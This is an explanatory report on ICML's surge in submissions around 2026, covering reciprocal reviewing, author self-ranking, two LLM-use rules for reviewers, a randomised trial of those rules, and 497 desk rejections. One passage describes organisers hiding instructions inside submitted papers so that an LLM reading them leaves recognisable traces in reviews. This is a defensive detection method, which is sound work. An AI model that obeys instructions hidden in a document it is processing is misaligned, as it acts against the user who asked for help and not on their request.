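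*Position* (2026), a paper on the danger that automated agents pose to conferences, ran an AI-text detector on the abstracts of NeurIPS and ICLR submissions. The average score for accepted NeurIPS papers rose from 0.12 to 0.44 over four meetings, and papers that were not accepted generally scored higher. Such detectors have trouble distinguishing abstracts written by AI from those only polished by it, so the scores show that authors were using AI tools more, but not that the tools produced extra papers.

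Preprints, the versions of papers that authors post online themselves, provide the best evidence against attributing the growth in ICML submissions simply to AI tools. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, analysed monthly submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Growth sped up sharply between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after the release of AI models that could work on their own for long periods. The increase was largest in mathematics, where monthly submissions doubled within a year. But the AI categories showed no similarly sharp acceleration. Machine learning preprints grew by 20 percent in the first nine months of 2025 and by 25 percent in the same months of 2026, while ICML's submissions almost doubled.

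AI tools may still have mattered in machine learning, where researchers took them up early and any effect could have built up gradually. But a 25 percent rise in preprints can't by itself account for a 98 percent rise in submissions at one conference. Either many of the extra submissions never appeared as preprints, or ICML attracted papers that would once have gone elsewhere, and both are plausible. A hastily generated paper takes little effort to submit, and its authors may not want to post it under their names. ICML also had room to catch up with other conferences. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. In *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, the forum user root (2025) counted 19,797 submissions for ICLR's 2026 meeting. Authors rejected by one of these conferences can revise and try the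 next, and ICML made trying cheaper when it dropped compulsory attendance.

Newcomers probably contributed too. At ICLR 2026, about 20 percent of submissions had no author qualified to review. A similar share at ICML would be about 4,800 main-track papers. Even if there had been no such papers the year before, they would account for less than half of the increase.

AI tools therefore fit the timing of the 2026 jump better than any other cause, but they probably explain only part of it, and the people who used them already had strong reasons to publish. The case for AI tools as a cause is stronger for the months that followed. ICLR 2027 received about 60,000 submissions, according to a social media post by the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026). That was three times as many as the year before, even though ICLR had limited each author to 20 papers and teams without a qualified reviewer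 to one.

### Workshops and position papers

The number of workshops also grew, from 30 in 2024 to 33 in 2025 and 44 in 2026. ICML holds them over two days after the main conference. Each covers a single subject, and outside researchers propose and run them. Most workshops don't publish formal proceedings, so they can accept unfinished work. The 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs internally, invited unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS and papers that ICML had already accepted, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*.

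Getting a workshop accepted at ICML is now harder than getting a paper accepted. ICML received 247 workshop proposals in 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 18 percent. The two workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, made every decision themselves, as they describe in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*. They first removed proposals with weaknesses such as unconfirmed speakers, which left about 70 that they thought would all have made great workshops. They then grouped these by subject and chose among them partly by personal taste. At least 60 of the 247 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs accepted only a handful of those to leave room for other subjects.

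In 2024, ICML added a track that publishes position papers in the proceedings. These papers argue for a view and usually have no new technical result, so they would do badly under the main track's criteria. ICML accepted 75 in the first year and 73 in the second, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2025). The 2026 totals imply 200 acceptances from 743 submissions, so the track grew faster than the conference as a whole.

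Newer subjects can enter ICML through workshops, as technical AI governance did. This field covers technical work that could help governments and others oversee AI, such as methods for testing models or checking that developers follow rules. Its first ICML workshop took place in Vancouver in 2025, in conjunction with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit. According to Longterm Wiki's *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop*, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $12,545 to ICML for the workshop, to bring machine learning researchers together with policy experts. The main track already took papers on safety, under the heading of trustworthy machine learning, but policy experts rarely write papers of that kind, and the workshop let them take part without passing the main track's review. In 2026 ICML accepted 44 workshops, including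 one called "Technical AI Governance Research".

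## How ICML selects papers when tens of thousands are submitted

Four program chairs were responsible for the final choice among the 23,918 main-track papers at ICML 2026. They could read only a tiny fraction, so they relied on a hierarchy of volunteers, many of whom had their own papers under review.

### From upload to decision

Authors registered a title, abstract and author list on OpenReview by January 23 and uploaded the full paper by January 28. The main text could be up to eight pages long. Authors had to remove anything that identified them because ICML's reviewing is double-blind, meaning reviewers don't know who wrote a paper and authors don't know who reviewed it. If a paper broke the rules on length, format or anonymity, the organisers could desk-reject it, which means turning it down without judging its merit.

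Reviewers bid on the papers they wanted to review, and software estimated how well each paper matched their expertise. ICML aimed to assign each reviewer five or six papers and did not allow reduced loads. Each main-track paper received 3.8 reviews on average. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 and their own confidence from 1 to 5. Authors saw the reviews in late March and could reply before the reviewers discussed the paper.

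An area chair ran that discussion, found replacements for missing reviewers, and wrote a "meta-review" recommending acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs compared recommendations across area chairs and discussed borderline papers. The program chairs made the final decisions, which authors received on April 30. The averages below use staff numbers from Kim and colleagues.

| Role | People in 2026 | Average load |
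| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | 17,886 | about 5 reviews |
| Area chair | 1,728 | about 14 papers |
| Senior area chair | 251 | about 95 papers |
| Program chair | 4 | about 6,000 papers |

The position track had its own reviewers and area chairs, and two chairs made its final decisions. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao reported receiving 16 papers as an area chair, substantially more than at any earlier conference, and having to find time for them on workdays and weekends.

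### Authors who must review

The number of reviewers has grown nearly as fast as submissions. ICML had 3,931 reviewers for 4,990 submissions in 2020, or about 1.3 submissions per reviewer. The ratio was 1.1 in 2025, when there were 10,943 reviewers, and rose to 1.4 in 2026, when the number of reviewers grew by 63 percent and submissions almost doubled.

ICML now requires authors to review, under a system called reciprocal reviewing, because it could not have found enough reviewers by invitation alone. Every paper must name one qualified author to review other papers, and anyone with four or more submissions must also review. A paper is exempt if none of its authors qualifies, or if all the qualified ones are already committed. To qualify, a reviewer needs research experience equivalent to a second-year graduate student's and at least two peer-reviewed papers in the field as a primary author.

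In 2026 ICML also let each person be the named reviewer for at most two of their own papers. Someone who covers two papers still contributes only about five reviews, while those papers need between seven and eight. ICML therefore gets enough reviews only if many reviewers cover a single paper or volunteer without submitting anything.

ICML enforces the duty to review through its *Peer-review Ethics*, under which a reviewer or area chair who misses deadlines, fails to communicate or writes poor reviews can lose every submission that lists them as an author. ICML also rewards the top quarter of reviewers with free registration. The threat of a penalty can get a review in by the deadline, but it can't ensure that the reviewer is interested in the paper or knows much about it.

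### Testing reviewers in 2020 and 2023

Aarti Singh and Hal Daumé III, the program chairs for 2020, worked with Ivan Stelmakh and Nihar Shah on studies of how ICML might cope with a shortage of experienced reviewers. In one, reported in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2021), they asked junior researchers, mostly students, to write a trial review. They admitted the 52 who did best to the regular reviewer pool and guided them through reviewing. Area chairs rated these newcomers' reviews more highly than those of the other reviewers. The experiment can't separate the effect of selecting reviewers by a test from the effect of guiding them. Reciprocal reviewing involves no such test, and ICML only encourages first-time reviewers to find a mentor.

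*Prior and Prejudice* (2021) used the same trial reviews for a second experiment. The researchers told some of the 133 participants, chosen at random, that the paper they were reviewing had been rejected elsewhere. Those participants gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is a reason against asking authors to disclose earlier rejections, although disclosure could help avoid repeated work when papers move between conferences.

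*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2023) tested whether the first reviewer to speak sways the others. At ICML 2020, the organisers arranged for either a more positive or a more negative reviewer to open the discussion of a paper. They found no evidence that this affected the decision on the paper.

Three years later, ICML drew on what authors know about their own work. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality, and collected 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers. They then adjusted the review scores with the isotonic mechanism, which finds the scores that agree with the author's ranking while minimising the sum of squared changes from the originals. If an author ranks paper A above paper B, but reviewers give A a 4 and B a 6, both papers end up with a 5. If the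 review scores already agree with the author's ranking, they stay the same.

The adjusted scores were better estimates of the average score a paper would get from many reviewers, so the rankings removed some of the luck from reviewing, though a paper's average score is only a rough guide to its worth. Authors also have an obvious reason to rank their papers dishonestly. Weijie Su had earlier proved that honest ranking is an author's best strategy under certain assumptions. One is that each further point of score is worth at least as much to the author as the last, which isn't true for an author who only wants to get every paper just over the acceptance line.

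In 2026, ICML adopted a cautious version of self-ranking, in which authors rank their own submissions. Su and Su presented self-ranking as a way to find low-quality reviews without giving reviewers more work. A large disagreement between an author's ranking and the review scores alerted the area chair, who could look more closely. The method can't help an author with only one submission.

### Two rules for LLMs

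ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. For 2026 the program chairs wanted a rule that people would be more likely to follow, and they surveyed past reviewers in November 2025. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues reported in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025) that about 40 percent of respondents strongly preferred a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred to use LLMs. The chairs decided on two rules.

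The conservative rule banned LLMs except for incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own writing. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review. Authors could require the conservative rule for their paper, but any who were also reviewers then had to be willing to follow it themselves.

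Demand for a ban was lower than the survey had suggested, which isn't surprising, since only 74 of the 500 people asked about these two options had replied. About half of them said they would require the ban as authors. In the actual choice, authors required it for 29 percent of papers, and only 16 percent of reviewers preferred it for themselves. Half of the reviewers said they would accept either rule. ICML put most of these under the ban, so it covered 63 percent of all reviewers.

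### What the 2026 trial measured

Kim and colleagues also used the two rules to run a randomised trial in two parts. They first took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive rule and assigned a random tenth of them to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban, which had a mean score of 3.31, and 26.5 percent of the others, which had a mean score of 3.32.

In the second part, they randomised reviewers who had no preference, assigning 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. There were 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group. The two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average. Reviewers under the permissive rule wrote slightly more in both parts. Area chairs rated reviews of permissive-rule papers slightly higher in the first part, but adjusting for review length halved that difference, and the second part showed no such difference.

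Many reviewers still broke the rules. In July 2026, after the review process had ended, 1,486 reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs completed an anonymous survey. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 22.5 percent admitted using an LLM. Of those under the permissive rule, 36.5 percent reported at least one use that the rule prohibited. Common explanations were too much work, too little time and uncertainty about what was allowed. The true violation rate under the ban may be higher, because the survey left out people ICML had already caught, and the most conscientious reviewers were more likely to reply.

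The trial therefore measures the effect of giving reviewers a rule, and provides much weaker evidence about the effect of using an LLM. If many reviewers in both groups use LLMs, the groups will differ only slightly even if LLM use has a large effect.

How small depends on how much the rules changed reviewers' behaviour, which is uncertain. An AI-text detector classified 48 percent of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the LLM ban, compared with 35 percent in the permissive group, a gap of 13 percentage points. Such detectors often mistake polished human writing for AI text, and they can't detect when a reviewer used an LLM only to understand the paper. Among all reviewers, not just those randomly assigned, LLM use reported in the survey differed by 69 points between the two rules.

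The trial's margin of error for the difference in scores was about 0.07 points either way. If the ban reduced LLM use by only 13 points, LLM use could still raise or lower a score by about half a point, which is a lot on a six-point scale. If it reduced use by 69 points, the effect could be no more than about a tenth of a point. (Both calculations assume that the rule affected scores only by changing LLM use.)

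The trial is good evidence that the choice between these two rules, as enforced in 2026, made little difference to which papers were accepted. It cannot show whether LLMs make reviewers better or worse judges. It also did not test whether the reviews were correct, since it measured quality by the area chairs' opinions.

### The 497 desk rejections

In March 2026, before the decisions, ICML announced that it had caught 506 of the reviewers who broke the ban, in 795 reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were the named reciprocal reviewers for a total of 497 papers, which ICML desk-rejected. The other 108 were not the named reviewer for any paper still under consideration. ICML also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*.

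The organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make an LLM leave recognisable traces in a review. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

The rejections also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong. A student could have a paper rejected, and lose months of waiting, because a co-author had misused an LLM while reviewing someone else's submission. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. Co-authors could do little to prevent the misuse, because ICML showed each reviewer's assigned rule only to that reviewer.

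The organisers replied that every offender had explicitly agreed to the ban and nobody who preferred the permissive rule had been placed under the ban. They said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They believed peer review depends on trust and hoped strong action would remind researchers to protect it.

This is a good reason to punish the reviewers, but a weaker reason to punish their co-authors. The better argument for punishing co-authors is that, under reciprocal reviewing, ICML reviewed each of these papers in return for work by its named reviewer, who had not done that work as agreed. ICML also has few other penalties that would matter to an unpaid volunteer. And although its rules allowed it to reject every paper by an offender, it rejected only those for which the offender was the named reviewer.

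Enforcement was also uneven. The 506 reviewers were about 5 percent of those under the ban, a far smaller share than later admitted using an LLM. The organisers acknowledged that their method might catch only some of the most careless cases. The method also flagged 2.9 percent of reviews under the permissive rule, about twice the rate under the ban, but ICML took no action on those. Reviewers under that rule could give a paper to an LLM, so a trace in the review did not prove misconduct.

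### Fewer papers or a different kind of review

Conferences are now trying to reduce submissions as well as police reviews. ICML lists "Submission Quotas and Reciprocal Reviewing" as a single policy for 2027. Quotas limit how many papers an author can submit, and the shared heading suggests that ICML will link them to the supply of reviewers. Two other conferences already do this. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25 papers per author, and both CVPR and ICLR limit teams without a qualified reviewer to one paper. If authors are still over a limit when full papers are due, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random.

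High limits on papers per author restrain only the most prolific authors, so they do little about growth that comes from many people each submitting a few papers. ICLR's submissions tripled despite its limits. The limit on teams without a qualified reviewer affects far more people, but most of them are newcomers.

Quotas, too, can penalise innocent co-authors. If a professor exceeds the limit, a student may lose their only paper. Cao, Li and colleagues argue that once papers have more than three authors, organisers cannot enforce such limits without harming people who stayed within them.

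In *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, Shah (2026) proposes charging authors less for papers with more co-authors. Dividing the cost equally would encourage cheating, since authors could add names to reduce their own share. Shah instead makes each author's cost proportional to 1/H, where H is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*a* for a paper with *a* authors. Under a model of how researchers assign credit, the lead author's share of the credit is also 1/H, so adding a name reduces their credit as fast as their cost and gains them nothing.

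The full rule adds a fixed amount for each paper, regardless of how many authors it has. Suppose organisers want to allow two papers to someone who always works alone and at most 20 to anyone. Each author gets a limit of 2, and a paper counts as 0.1 + 0.9/H towards the limit of each of its authors. A five-author paper counts as about 0.49, so someone who writes only such papers can submit four, compared with two under a fixed quota of two and ten under equal division.

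The protection against cheating depends on the credit model. If employers just count accepted papers, as some technology firms seem to do when they screen applicants, an author loses little by sharing credit and could still gain from adding coauthors. The rule would limit that gain, because the number of papers allowed rises slowly and has a ceiling, but would not eliminate it.

ACL Rolling Review, which manages reviewing for language-processing conferences, goes further in its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). It received about 17,000 papers in May 2026, 38 percent of them from authors with no available publication record. Since October 2026, it has reviewed only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. Authors must provide a qualified person to review or to oversee reviewing, and papers without one enter a lottery for any spare places. This limits the workload, but a newcomer's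 good paper may go unread because it lost the lottery.

Other researchers would rather change how reviewing works. In the 2026 ICML survey, respondents asked for fewer papers per reviewer, better matching and more recognition for good reviews. Some wanted ICML to provide an approved LLM whose use it could monitor. About 54 percent supported a trial of clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, though many of them wanted it to be optional for authors. Another 30 percent opposed the trial. NeurIPS is already running an experiment in which volunteers review without an LLM, with open-ended help from one, or with structured help.

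AI reviewers could catch some errors that people miss. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that the researchers had planted in a paper. But reviewers must also judge originality and significance, and survey respondents were much less willing to let LLMs do this than to let them polish text or explain a paper. Some objected on principle to giving a machine a duty that colleagues owe each other.

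A lighter workload, the most popular request, also depends on the number of papers. To cut the average load from about five reviews to four in 2026, ICML would have needed about 5,400 more reviewers or about a quarter fewer main-track papers. It had already drafted most of the obvious candidates, so a lighter load would probably require fewer submissions or fewer human reviews per paper. The first test of ICML's new quotas will be the January 22 deadline for full papers at ICML 2027.
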